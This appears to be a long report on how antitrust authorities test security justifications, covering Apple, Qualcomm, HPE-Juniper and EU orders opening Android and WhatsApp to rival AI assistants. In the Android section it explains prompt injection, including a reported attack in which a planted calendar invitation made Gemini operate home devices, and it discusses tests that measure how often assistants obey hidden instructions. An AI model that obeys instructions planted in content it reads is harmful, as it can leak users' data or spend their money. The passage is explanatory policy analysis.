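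The Supreme Court declined to hear the antitrust claims in January 2024. Later litigation has concerned links to outside payment systems, which the judge had ordered Apple to allow under California law. Apple (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review rulings on contempt and on how widely that order applies. Neither question would reopen the security evidence.

### A hired adviser and opposing experts

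The two results are compatible because the rules differ. RET2 thought malicious apps were the main danger to ordinary phone users, which supports checking apps and weakens the case for controlling engines. But differences in procedure also explain part of the contrast.

On malware, the judge compared Apple's store with unrestricted sideloading, the comparison most favourable to Apple. The CMA said it would compare the WebKit rule with a market in which other engines were subject to appropriate safeguards. The burden of proof also differed. Epic lost because it did not work out an alternative in enough detail, whereas the CMA only needed to conclude that other ways of managing the risk were likely to work.

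Both also had to decide how much phone buyers care about security. In both cases, Apple submitted surveys in which large numbers of iPhone owners rated security as important. The CMA gave more weight to a survey it had commissioned itself, which asked people to choose up to five reasons for buying their phone. Only 14% chose security features, which came eleventh out of 13. The CMA also treated phones and browsers as different markets, so benefits to competition between phones could count only if they led to more competition between browsers. The American appeals court left a similar question open, because Epic had not raised it in time.

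A hired adviser can tell an authority which dangers are common and which alternatives are workable, without being paid to reach a particular answer. The CMA could also demand confidential data from several companies, which a single plaintiff would have struggled to obtain. But Apple could not question RET2 in public, and much of the evidence is blacked out in the published decision. In Oakland each side could challenge the other's witnesses in front of the judge, and those challenges discredited Federighi's claim about the Mac. In a trial, though, the judge mostly hears the evidence that the parties choose to present. No neutral expert told her how much malware Apple's reviewers stop, and neither side produced a reliable figure.

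An Australian court has since heard much of the same evidence. At a 16-week trial in Melbourne, according to MLex, Apple brought experts and senior executives, most of them from the United States, to argue that blocking sideloading and other app stores prevented malware and fraud. Apple's security case impressed Justice Jonathan Beach, as it had an earlier judge, but in August 2025 he ruled that Apple had misused its market power because of the effect its restrictions had on competition.

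## Qualcomm and HPE–Juniper: national security claims made by other parts of government

Apple had to defend its security claims with evidence that its opponents, or an adviser hired by the authority, could examine. In two American communications cases, officials from other parts of government made the security claim and kept some or all of their reasons secret. In 2019 such a claim helped the chip maker Qualcomm win a suspension of an order that the FTC had obtained against it. In 2025 the Justice Department let Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) keep its rival Juniper Networks, after intelligence officials argued that the merger would strengthen a competitor to Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment.

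### "No license, no chips"

Qualcomm makes modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks. It also owns patents that every phone must use to meet network standards, and it had promised standards bodies that it would license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. From 2006 to 2016 it sold over 90% of the modem chips for one family of third-generation networks, and from 2011 to 2016 it sold at least 70% of the modem chips for the best fourth-generation phones.

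The FTC sued Qualcomm in January 2017. Qualcomm sold chips only to phone makers that had taken a patent licence, a policy known as "no license, no chips". It charged them a royalty on every phone, whoever made the chip, and it refused to license its patents to rival chip makers. The FTC argued that phone makers could not risk losing Qualcomm's chips by contesting the royalty in court, so Qualcomm could charge more than its patents were worth. It said the excess acted as a tax on phones that contained a rival's chip.

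Judge Lucy Koh agreed with the FTC in May 2019, after a ten-day trial. She ordered Qualcomm to license its rivals, to sell chips to customers whether or not they had a patent licence, and to renegotiate its contracts. On 3 July she refused to suspend the order during the appeal, according to Bloomberg News' *Qualcomm loses bid to pause FTC antitrust ruling* (2019).

### What the Defense and Energy departments swore

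Two weeks later the U.S. Department of Justice, the other federal antitrust authority, took Qualcomm's side. In *United States' Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm's Motion for Partial Stay* (2019), its Antitrust Division told the appeals court that Koh had misread antitrust law and that her order could threaten national security. The division attached sworn statements from Ellen Lord, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, and Max Everett, the Energy Department's chief information officer.

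Lord argued that Qualcomm's revenue pays for the research that has made it the American leader in fifth-generation (5G) networks and given it influence over the 5G standards. If Qualcomm weakened, Chinese companies, including Huawei, would gain influence over those standards, and Chinese law requires companies to support the country's intelligence services. The Pentagon also bought directly from Qualcomm, which was sometimes the only supplier on a classified project and could not be replaced in the short term. Everett added that his department, which looks after the nuclear arsenal, used Qualcomm chips in the control systems that protect its sites. He expected critical decisions on 5G standards within two years.

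The weak point in the argument was the claim that the court order would reduce Qualcomm's research spending. Neither official estimated how much revenue the company would lose or how much research it would cut. Lord warned against measures that "inappropriately" reduced Qualcomm's revenue, but whether Koh's order was appropriate was the question on appeal. Koh had also found that Qualcomm's practices helped to drive several competitors out of the market. If she was right, the Pentagon depended so heavily on one company partly because of the conduct she had banned.

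The FTC (2019) replied within two days that the order still let Qualcomm collect the fair value of its patents. It argued that Qualcomm could protect its research if its income fell, because between 2015 and 2017 it had spent $16.2 billion on research and $25.6 billion on dividends and share buybacks. The FTC contrasted the officials' two statements with a 2008 case in which naval officers had explained specifically how an injunction would disrupt their anti-submarine training. It added that only Congress can exempt a company from antitrust law. The FTC went too far in claiming that nothing in the statements suggested any effect on research. Licensing made up about two-thirds of Qualcomm's value, and Koh considered its royalties unreasonably high, so her order would probably have cost it a lot of money.

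Part of Lord's statement came from a different dispute. In March 2018 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government panel that screens foreign takeovers, was examining a hostile bid for Qualcomm by Broadcom, which was then based abroad. A Treasury official wrote to the companies that most of the panel's concerns were classified, BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported. President Trump blocked the bid a week later. Financier Worldwide's *Broadcom bid for Qualcomm could be quashed* quotes the official's prediction that China would "compete robustly to fill any void left by" Qualcomm. Lord's statement repeats that sentence in nearly the same words, but gives the cause as a loss of Qualcomm's ability to invest instead of the takeover. The panel had feared that one particular buyer would cut long-term research, and that fear is poor evidence of what Qualcomm would do under a court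 order. The official had also praised Qualcomm's "dominant role" in American telecommunications. Lord changed this to "a leading role", which suited Qualcomm better in a monopoly case.

### A stay and a reversal

On 23 August 2019 the Ninth Circuit (2019), the federal appeals court for the western states, granted a stay that suspended the main parts of the order. The judges saw serious legal questions about Koh's ruling and thought that Qualcomm could not easily undo renegotiated contracts if it later won. They considered national security only when weighing the public interest. Judges usually equate the public interest with the position of a government agency that opposes a stay, but here they could not because "the government itself is divided". They mentioned the two departments' warning in a single sentence, without asking for evidence or deciding whether it was true. The stay lasted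 almost a year, during which Qualcomm could keep its licensing terms.

The Ninth Circuit reversed the lower court's decision in August 2020 (*FTC v. Qualcomm*). It held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its rivals, and that its royalties did not handicap rival chips because a phone maker paid the same royalty whichever chip it used. If Qualcomm had broken its promise about fair terms, the court said, the remedy lay in contract or tort law. The court staff's summary of the ruling gives only antitrust grounds, none of which depends on 5G or China. Cotter (2020), in *Two Errors in the Ninth Circuit's Qualcomm Opinion*, criticised other parts of the ruling but did not find its conclusions about dealing with rivals and charging high prices altogether unexpected. The security claim therefore probably affected when Qualcomm had to change its business but had little or no effect on who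 won.

Nobody questioned Lord or Everett under oath, because they signed their statements after Koh had refused the stay, and appeals courts do not hear witnesses. The Justice Department had earlier asked Koh for a separate hearing on the remedy, but she declined. The FTC was probably wrong to defend her decision, because at such a hearing it could have asked the Pentagon which provisions of the order caused the danger, compared the answer with Qualcomm's research budget, and offered to delay those provisions.

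### A rival to Huawei

HPE agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper for $14 billion. Both companies sell large wireless networks for businesses, governments and other organisations. HPE was the second-largest seller in the United States and Juniper the third. Together with Cisco, the market leader, they had more than 70% of sales. Juniper had raised its North American share from 1.7% to 10.7% in five years, and HPE had started internal projects to catch up with it. The Justice Department sued to block the merger in January 2025.

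HPE and Juniper argued that their merger would protect against national security risks by creating a strong American supplier, according to RCR Wireless' *HPE, Juniper merger wins DoJ approval* (2025). Vasant and Fortes' *National security rationale for HPE-Juniper didn't persuade Biden, Trump enforcers* (2025) reports that the companies made this argument to the Antitrust Division under both Biden and Trump without persuading its enforcers.

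The department nevertheless settled on 27 June 2025, less than two weeks before the trial. A month later, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the intelligence agencies had intervened to persuade the department that the merger was essential to competing with Huawei. An unnamed senior national security official said that blocking the deal would have "hindered American companies and empowered" Chinese ones. The reasoning, a source told Fortune (2025), was that Huawei can sell a customer every part of a network, and the merged company would be a "bulwark" in markets Huawei might otherwise dominate. The agencies published no analysis to support this.

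The argument is plausible, because some buyers prefer a single supplier. Anyone testing it would have wanted to know how many customers had chosen Huawei for that reason, in which countries, and why Cisco could not win them. The reported benefit was also largely abroad, while the lawsuit was about American buyers. Since 1963 the Supreme Court has not let merging firms offset harm in one market with gains in another.

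The Antitrust Division also proposed a less restrictive alternative, in which HPE would buy Juniper but sell Juniper's wireless business. HPE would still have had its own wireless products and the rest of Juniper to compete with Huawei. HPE replied that the businesses were too entangled to separate. It is not publicly known whether the intelligence officials considered this option.

### How the claim reached the Justice Department

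Twelve states and the District of Columbia intervened in the case and spent almost three months collecting documents and testimony. Judge Casey Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what they found in the *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026).

HPE had hired three lobbyists in January 2025. On 21 May one of them, Arthur Schwartz, and HPE's legal chief, John Schultz, met the deputy director of the CIA and a senior Pentagon official. Schwartz later spoke to the CIA's director, and HPE executives spoke to an official of the National Security Agency. The CIA's director and other intelligence officials expressed support for HPE about a month after the May meetings. They had heard the company's case first, though they may have reached that view independently.

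The head of the Antitrust Division, Gail Slater, met HPE on 5 June. Her deputy Roger Alford testified that she disputed that forming national champions through mergers would make the country safer. HPE appealed to Slater's superiors because, it said, the Division's position on a settlement was inconsistent and it worried that the Division was not taking the security benefits seriously. On 18 June Schultz and a lobbyist discussed national security and the coming trial with Chad Mizelle, the department's chief of staff. Nine days later another senior official, Stanley Woodward, settled the case. The settlement required HPE to sell Instant On, a business with about 0.1% of the American market, and license some of Juniper's software to a competitor. The Division's staff appear to have taken no part in negotiations with HPE after 10 June, though the department says that Woodward discussed the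 matter with them.

The Justice Department dismissed Alford and his colleague William Rinner, who had opposed the terms, in July 2025. It accused them of insubordination, but Alford says it was punishing them for their objections. Slater resigned in February 2026. Alford and Rinner had also been involved in the Qualcomm dispute. Rinner's name is on the department's 2019 filing in support of Qualcomm. In a speech two months before that filing, Alford had criticised the use of antitrust law to support national champions or enhance national security, and the FTC quoted the speech against his own department.

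### The public-interest review

The Tunney Act of 1974 requires a judge to decide whether an antitrust settlement with the Justice Department serves the public interest. It also requires the companies to disclose their contacts with the government about the settlement. Pitts ruled that HPE should have disclosed its contacts with the CIA, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency. HPE had argued that those conversations were not about the settlement, but this is hard to accept because it said in the same brief that it had gone to officials above the Division partly because of the security argument. The government had also failed to disclose other remedies it had considered.

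Pitts approved the settlement on 12 August 2026, and MLex's *HPE-Juniper judge enters final judgment approving settlement with US DOJ* (2026) reports the final judgment. He accepted that the merger may lessen competition and that the remedies would give only limited help. But the government might have lost at trial, since the merged company would have about 27% of the market and judges generally presume harm at 30%. It could also have dropped the lawsuit, leaving HPE to keep Juniper without conditions. He left the states free to sue on their own.

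The judge did not assess the security claim, so it played no part in his decision that the settlement served the public, although officials had described it to reporters as a major reason for the settlement. Apart from the states' complaints about backroom dealing, he had no evidence of wider effects on the public. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*, from the California Attorney General's office, says the settlement was approved "under duress". According to the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026), legal experts asked whether the Act can still police such deals.

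### Evidence the authority cannot see

Intelligence agencies have good reasons to protect their sources, and a security claim can be true even if the evidence for it is secret. But secret evidence does not go through the checks that exposed weak claims in other cases. AT&T's own papers undermined its case for protective devices, and Apple's head of software lost credibility under questioning. The FTC could at least attack Lord's reasoning, because she had signed a public statement, whereas opponents of the HPE settlement had only remarks by unnamed officials.

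The agencies that make these claims also do not have to weigh both sides of a question and give reasons, as a regulator such as the FDA does. The Pentagon was Qualcomm's customer and wanted a strong supplier, and it would not have borne the cost of more expensive phones. Security can also be a reason for antitrust enforcement. The American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies, objected that the HPE merger would concentrate the supply of network technology among fewer companies.

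American judges can read classified documents in private. In some British cases, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates challenge secret evidence on behalf of a party that may not see it. Competition authorities could use similar procedures. The Antitrust Division could have asked the intelligence agencies for a written assessment of whether the merger would take any customers from Huawei, both with and without Juniper's wireless business. Staff with clearance could have read the full version, and the judge could have received an unclassified summary.

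That would not have been enough in 2025, because the Division had already considered and rejected the security argument. Its superiors could overrule it without explaining publicly why they thought the Division was wrong.

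## Rival AI assistants on Android and WhatsApp

The officials who supported the HPE merger on security grounds never had to defend their reasons in public. Under EU law, however, a company that keeps rivals off its own platform has to justify the exclusion. The European Commission has applied this rule to AI assistants, which are programs such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer questions and can carry out tasks on a user's phone. Google says that giving rival assistants deep access to Android phones would endanger users, and Meta argued that rival chatbots strained the systems behind WhatsApp.

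### When a platform owner may refuse access

In *Bronner* (1998), a case about newspaper delivery, the Court of Justice ruled that a dominant firm may usually refuse rivals access to its infrastructure unless, among other things, they cannot do without it. The Court relaxed this rule in February 2025 in a dispute over Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's dashboard screen. Google admitted apps only through templates, which are standard designs for each type of app. The energy company Enel asked Google to admit JuicePass, an app for finding and booking charging points for electric cars. Google refused, citing security and the work needed to build a new template, and in 2021 the Italian competition authority fined it about €102 million.

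The Court held that a dominant firm can break the law by refusing access to a platform it built for others to use, even if rivals could manage without it. The law professor Schrepel (2026) points out in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* that the Court treated the firm's having already given other companies access as evidence that it had built the platform for them.

The Court also held that when no template exists for an app, the firm may refuse access if granting it through a template would in itself compromise the platform's security or integrity, given the app's properties, or if other technical reasons make a template impossible. Otherwise the firm must build one within a reasonable time, and may charge a fair price for it. A firm that refuses on security grounds therefore has to show how that particular app would compromise the platform. The effort of building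 a template can justify taking longer, but not refusing.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is stricter. Its Article 6(7) obliges gatekeepers, the platforms that the Commission has designated under the Act, to give other companies free access to the same operating-system features that their own services use. The Commission does not have to show harm to competition. Under the integrity defence, a gatekeeper can take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to keep interoperability from compromising the integrity of the system, if it duly justifies them.

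In March 2025 the Commission explained how it read this defence when it ordered Apple to open the iPhone's operating system to other companies' headphones, watches and similar devices. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) quotes the main passages. The Commission said lawmakers had considered letting gatekeepers invoke cybersecurity and data protection as well, but had decided on integrity alone. It also said a gatekeeper could not restrict other companies merely because it did not trust them, since trust is a subjective judgement that nobody else can verify. Without verifiability, it wrote, a gatekeeper "retains broad discretion to abuse its power". Apple could therefore impose only conditions that somebody independent could check. The Commission made some of Apple's own duties just as easy to check by setting figures for delay and bandwidth on one wireless feature, as Wolters Kluwer's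 *All for One and One for None* notes. Apple has challenged the decision in the General Court.

Integrity is hard to separate from security. A watch that secretly copied its owner's messages would harm the owner without damaging the iPhone's software. The separation is even harder with AI assistants, because the main danger is to the user's data and money.

In a joint statement of July 2024, the European Commission, the CMA, the FTC and the US Justice Department had already said they would look closely at any claim that letting AI products work together requires sacrifices in privacy or security. They did not explain how they would test such a claim.

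### Eleven features

Rival assistants run on Android phones, but they can do much less there than Gemini. Scott Morton (2026) gives the example of AppSearch, a shared store of data from the phone's apps, in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*. Google opens it only to the one assistant set as the phone's default. She argues that because people normally carry one phone, an assistant that works badly on it has no other good way to reach them.

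The European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026, published draft measures on 27 April and adopted its decision on 16 July. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) lists 11 features that Google, which Alphabet owns, must open to rival assistants. For five of them, Google may first require an assistant to be certified.

| Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | May Google require a certificate? |
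| --- | --- | --- |
| Home-button press | Open when the user holds the home button, and use what is on the screen | No |
| Always-on wake word | Respond to its own spoken phrase, even when the display is off | No |
| Central app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions unprompted, using the screen, location and similar signals | Yes |
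| Ambient data | Receive a live feed from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured integration | Carry out tasks inside apps, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate virtual window by imitating the user | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings, such as turning off Bluetooth | Yes |
| Google's on-device models | Use AI models that are already on the phone | No |
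| Its own on-device models | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google must provide all this free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It must also give rivals any new function of these features as soon as its own services get it. Google must comply by the release of Android 18, or by 1 August 2027 at the latest, but has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time.

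Certification covers the features that let an assistant search across apps, anticipate what the user wants or act on the user's behalf. It does not cover the live microphone and camera feed, which seems at least as intrusive. Rivals can access that feed under the same consent and awareness rules as Google. The Commission may have reasoned that users understand what a microphone permission means but cannot easily foresee what an assistant will do inside their banking app.

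### Google's objections

Google replied on the day of the decision with *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*. Google argues that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help to vet them, and that the decision would give outside apps powerful permissions without that check. It says the Commission discounted "extensive evidence of user harm", but the statement includes none of this evidence. The statement quotes a warning from the EU's cybersecurity agency that security fundamentals matter more than ever in the age of AI, but this warning applies to Gemini as much as to its rivals.

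The danger is real, because an assistant reads e-mails, web pages and messages that strangers have written, and may mistake text in them for instructions from its user. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. An attacker may get an assistant that can only answer questions to give a wrong answer, and may get one that can control other apps to send out the user's files or place an order. But Gemini has the same weakness. In August 2025 Israeli researchers showed that instructions hidden in a calendar invitation could make Gemini operate lights and a boiler in a home. Google has since added defences. Reserving deep access for Gemini reduces the number of assistants that attackers can hijack, but it does not make Gemini safe.

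Phone makers might also not vet Gemini's rivals neutrally, because some have earned money from Google. Scott Morton recalls that Google paid Android phone makers, among others, to make its search engine the default.

The Commission relies heavily on consent, since users choose which assistants to install and which features those assistants can access. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a technology blog post, doubts that this protects users much, because most people have no idea which programs run in the background on their own computers. Scott Morton has the opposite worry, writing that platform owners have defeated users' choices by surrounding them with burdensome permissions and warnings. The Commission forbids Google to add "unnecessarily cumbersome settings" or extra friction, but judging whether a warning screen informs users or scares them off requires knowing what the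 assistant could do.

Daring Fireball also complains that Google may apply "no checks and balances or oversight" to other companies' assistants, but the certification rules contradict this. Its prediction that no major assistant will use the new features is more plausible. After years of forbidding other browser engines on iPhones, Apple built a way for them to run in the EU. According to Daring Fireball, nobody has released one, because the EU market alone does not justify the cost. If the same happens on Android, nobody will learn from experience whether Google's fears were justified.

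### What changed between April and July

The April draft contained no certification scheme. In its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026), the European Commission asked interested companies whether the measures would work, whether anything was missing, how hard they would be to adopt and whether the dates were realistic. None of the questions was about danger to users. The Commission does not publish the answers, although Google may see them.

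Some respondents objected in principle. Apple (2026), which has its own operating system to protect, argued that the law did not let the Commission require access for uses that a gatekeeper does not pursue with its own services. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, accepted that all assistants should have ordinary access but proposed reserving deep access for those certified under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. It also criticised the Commission for having no mechanism to revise access rights as assistants turn into agents that act without continuous supervision.

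The final decision has two levels of access, much like EPICENTER's proposal, but it puts Google in charge of the certificates. A public standard would have been more neutral, but most of the Cyber Resilience Act's obligations, as adopted, apply only from December 2027, four months after Google's deadline.

The Commission also changed other parts of the draft:

- The draft had 13 features. The Commission no longer lists proactive suggestions or access to Google's own apps separately, but it now describes the suggestions under context-aware intelligence, and access to Gmail, Calendar and six other Google apps under structured integration. Wolters Kluwer counts differently and treats proactive suggestions as dropped.
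- Most features had a deadline of 1 January 2027, seven months earlier than in the decision.
- For several features, the draft told Google to provide particular APIs, the documented interfaces through which one program calls another. The decision more often describes what rivals must be able to do and lets Google choose the method.
- Google would have had to supply public versions of five kinds of progress report. Now it must do so automatically only for the final report on each feature, and for the others only if the Commission asks.

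Wolters Kluwer argues that the last two changes weaken supervision. Any developer can test a published API against its documentation and cite a public report to support a complaint. If the rule only describes an outcome, the Commission has to test whether rival assistants perform as well as Gemini, and it may lack the staff to do that. This is a fair concern, although a rule about outcomes is also harder for Google to satisfy with an API that works badly.

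### Certification by a competitor

Google must publish draft conditions for certification by 1 February 2027, consult other companies and the Commission on them, and publish the final version by 1 May. It must accept applications from that day, and each assessment may take at most four weeks. A company that applies immediately could get an answer before June, two months before the features have to be available. The conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and Google may not add further commercial requirements.

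The Commission says that Google and independent third parties will certify assistants. But according to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves those third parties, may revoke any certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Wolters Kluwer also points out that the five restricted features are almost exactly the ones that matter most to a competing assistant, so no rival can match Gemini until it is certified.

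Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause severe and immediate harm to users. The decision does not specify how strong the evidence must be. Wolters Kluwer compares this power to the tools Google already uses to disable harmful apps remotely, which have sometimes blocked harmless apps.

In the nail gun case, the EU court objected to a dominant firm acting alone. That objection is weaker here, because no public body approves AI assistants before release and an attacker who has hijacked one can empty an account in minutes. It therefore makes sense to let Google act first, provided that somebody independent quickly reviews what it did. A body that Google appoints is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer.

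### Can anyone check "adequately hardened"?

The decision allows Google to require an assistant to have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret and act on what the user wants, and to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the risks of an AI system that acts by itself. Wolters Kluwer's sharpest criticism is that the Commission cannot test these conditions as it can test an API, so people will have to review Google's judgement case by case.

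The criticism of the wording is right, because nobody can tell from the word "adequately" whether an assistant passes. But Google still has to turn it into detailed terms, and people can measure hardening. Security researchers already hide malicious instructions in e-mails and web pages, give an assistant ordinary tasks, and count how often it obeys the attacker. A certifier could publish such a test and set a maximum failure rate. American regulators did something similar when they replaced vague fears about harm to the telephone network with limits on voltage and signal strength.

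But an assistant is harder to certify than a telephone. Attackers can study a published test and invent a trick it doesn't cover, so passing shows only that the assistant resists known attacks. The certifier would also have to repeat the test whenever a company changes its model, which can happen every few weeks.

Someone also has to choose the maximum failure rate, and Gemini's own rate is the obvious reference point. If Gemini obeyed two planted instructions in a hundred, Google could hardly require its rivals to obey none. The ban on discriminatory conditions suggests that Gemini should take the same test, but neither the Commission's summary nor Wolters Kluwer's account mentions such a requirement. Without it, Google could apply a double standard like the one that undermined AT&T's case for protective devices.

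The other conditions are less defensible. "Advanced reasoning" has little to do with safety, and requiring it could exclude a small company whose assistant performs one simple task reliably. Google may also ask whether a developer "remains abreast of emerging AI-based vulnerabilities" and has policies for monitoring its assistant's resilience. A certifier can confirm that such policies exist, but they reveal little about how the assistant behaves under attack. These conditions come close to a test of whether Google trusts the developer, which the Commission had ruled out for Apple.

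The Commission has also widened the grounds for restricting access. It told Apple that only integrity counts, but it lets Google set standards for "privacy, security and integrity". Wolters Kluwer thinks this is most likely because the Commission regards assistants that act for their users as riskier than headphones and watches. That would be a good reason to treat the two companies differently. However, when Wolters Kluwer wrote on 22 July, the Commission had published the measures but not its reasoning, which does not appear to have come out since. Outsiders therefore cannot see what Google's "extensive evidence" contained or why the Commission discounted it.

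### Search data

On the same day, the Commission decided how Google must share search data with rival search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search. The data include what people search for and which results they click, and the rivals need them to improve their own results. Google must start sharing the data in January 2027, at a price set by a formula in the decision.

Removing names from search data is not enough to protect users' privacy, because people search for their own relatives, streets and illnesses. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and *New York Times* reporters identified one woman from her searches.

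The Commission dealt with this risk in more detail than it did for Android. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes a multi-layered anonymisation method that the Commission developed with internal and external privacy experts. It followed draft guidelines written jointly with the European Data Protection Board. Google may assess whether giving the data to a particular company would pose serious security or privacy risks, and the Commission may change the method, partly on the basis of an independent evaluation.

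Google still objects that it would be exposing private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation or users' knowledge or consent, and that the data could reveal business secrets and endanger national security. It has an obvious interest in keeping the data, which help make its search engine hard to beat. But it is right about timing, because nobody can recall search records once other companies have copied them, whereas Google can withdraw an assistant's certificate. The Commission should therefore have the independent evaluation done before January and publish the result.

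Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google has appealed against both decisions at the EU General Court on privacy and security grounds. Google also argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). An appeal does not in itself suspend a Commission decision, so Google has to keep preparing to comply unless a judge orders otherwise.

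### WhatsApp

Meta's dispute with the authorities concerned a platform that rivals were already using. Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API, which Meta opened to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. AI companies then used it to offer their assistants as WhatsApp contacts. The Spanish assistant Luzia became available in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta did not charge for the replies these assistants sent to users.

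On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from the interface. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones, and it left Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp. A Meta spokesperson gave a technical reason, saying that chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", according to Newswav's *Italy orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms blocking rival AI chatbots*.

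Meta's claim that rival assistants strain WhatsApp's systems is plausible, because people send an assistant far more messages than they send an airline or a shop. But Meta does not appear to have published figures on the strain, and it could have taken milder steps, such as limiting each provider's traffic or charging what the traffic costs. In March 2026 it readmitted the assistants for a fee, so its systems could evidently carry the traffic if the providers paid for it.

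The Italian authority was the first to act. It had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta abused its dominance by building Meta AI into WhatsApp and giving it more prominence than competing services. In November it widened the case to cover the new terms, and OpenAI and two smaller AI companies asked to take part. The Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) announced in December that Meta had to suspend the terms during the investigation. The authority believed the terms could restrict competition and harm consumers, and it did not accept the alleged strain as a reason to keep the ban in force. Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" and said it would appeal.

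Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* argues that, under the Android Auto judgment, the new terms were probably unlawful in themselves. That goes a little too far, because the judgment also lets a firm prove a technical justification.

The Commission opened its own case in December 2025. On 4 March 2026, after the Commission had threatened an urgent order, Meta introduced a fee of about 5 to 13 cents per message, depending on the user's country. At that rate, a user who received ten replies a day would cost an assistant's provider roughly €15 to €40 a month. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said that this was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

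On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the free access to WhatsApp that had existed before October 2025. The order was an interim measure, which requires an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes it as the second such order under the current rules, after one against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019.

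The Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion, according to MLex's summary of the full decision, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Ribera told reporters that Meta only had to "go back to what they were doing by themselves until January" and did not have to build anything new or burdensome (European Commission, 2026).

Meta's record is good evidence that its systems could handle the traffic of 2025, but weaker evidence for 2029, because the number of messages may grow enormously while access remains free. Meta can presumably still apply any general limits on business traffic in its old terms. In its public reply to the order, as Chan quotes it, Meta complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that European businesses pay for. It did not mention strain on its systems. The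 Commission can assess this argument about price without engineers.

The legal basis is new, and the courts may not accept it. Of the 676 Commission decisions Schrepel analysed, only the WhatsApp order cites Android Auto. The Commission treated the interface as something Meta had built for others, so it did not have to show that assistants cannot do without WhatsApp. It also held that a firm that has voluntarily granted access to such a platform cannot later argue that the access weakens its incentive to invest. This reasoning could make companies more cautious about opening a platform. A company that opens one as an experiment and then finds a security problem would have to rely on the technical justification that Android Auto allows.

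Schrepel also notes that no earlier Commission order under Article 102 had set a price of zero. Under Android Auto, a firm may charge a fair fee for the work of opening its platform, and the Commission has left open what fee Meta could lawfully charge.

In *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, the law firm Steptoe disputes the legal test. It argues that the Commission will have to meet the full standard of proof in the main case, and that one decisive question will be whether assistants need WhatsApp or merely find it attractive. It also notes that in 2001 an EU court suspended interim measures against the data company IMS Health within months, and that the Commission eventually withdrew them.

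Meta said it would appeal against the Commission's order too. The main investigation has no deadline, and the Commission's rejection of the strain claim remains provisional until that investigation ends.

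## Technical staff and outside experts at competition authorities

In February 2027, officials at the European Commission will have to decide whether Google's draft conditions for certifying AI assistants measure danger or keep out rivals. Few officials at competition authorities are trained to do that. May, a competition expert at the OECD, expects the authorities to hire more AI specialists but doubts that the mix of their staff will change drastically (*Generative AI Use by Competition Authorities*, 2026).

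### The technical teams

Several authorities have nevertheless set up technical teams since 2018, and some can call on teams elsewhere in government.

| Team | Set up | Latest known size | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTC Office of Technology | February 2023 | Roughly two dozen planned in 2023 | Helps with investigations and lawsuits, advises on policy |
| CMA Data, Technology and Analytics unit | Announced October 2018 | More than 80 in April 2024 | Data analysis, forensics, technical advice on cases |
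| European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (European Commission) | April 2023 | About 30 at launch | Studies the algorithms of large online platforms |
| AI Office (European Commission) | 2024 | More than 125 in 2025, in all professions | Supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act |
| PEReN (French government) | August 2020 | About 20 | Data science and software for French regulators |

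When the FTC opened its Office of Technology, it said it could no longer rely only on engaging experts case by case. It planned to hire about 12 people, which would roughly double its number of technologists, according to Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*. The FTC says its technologists include security engineers, software engineers and machine-learning specialists. In the FTC's review of the office's work up to January 2025, staff wrote that interoperability, privacy and security are not inherently at odds, and that the agency would check whether any claim that they conflict was a pretext.

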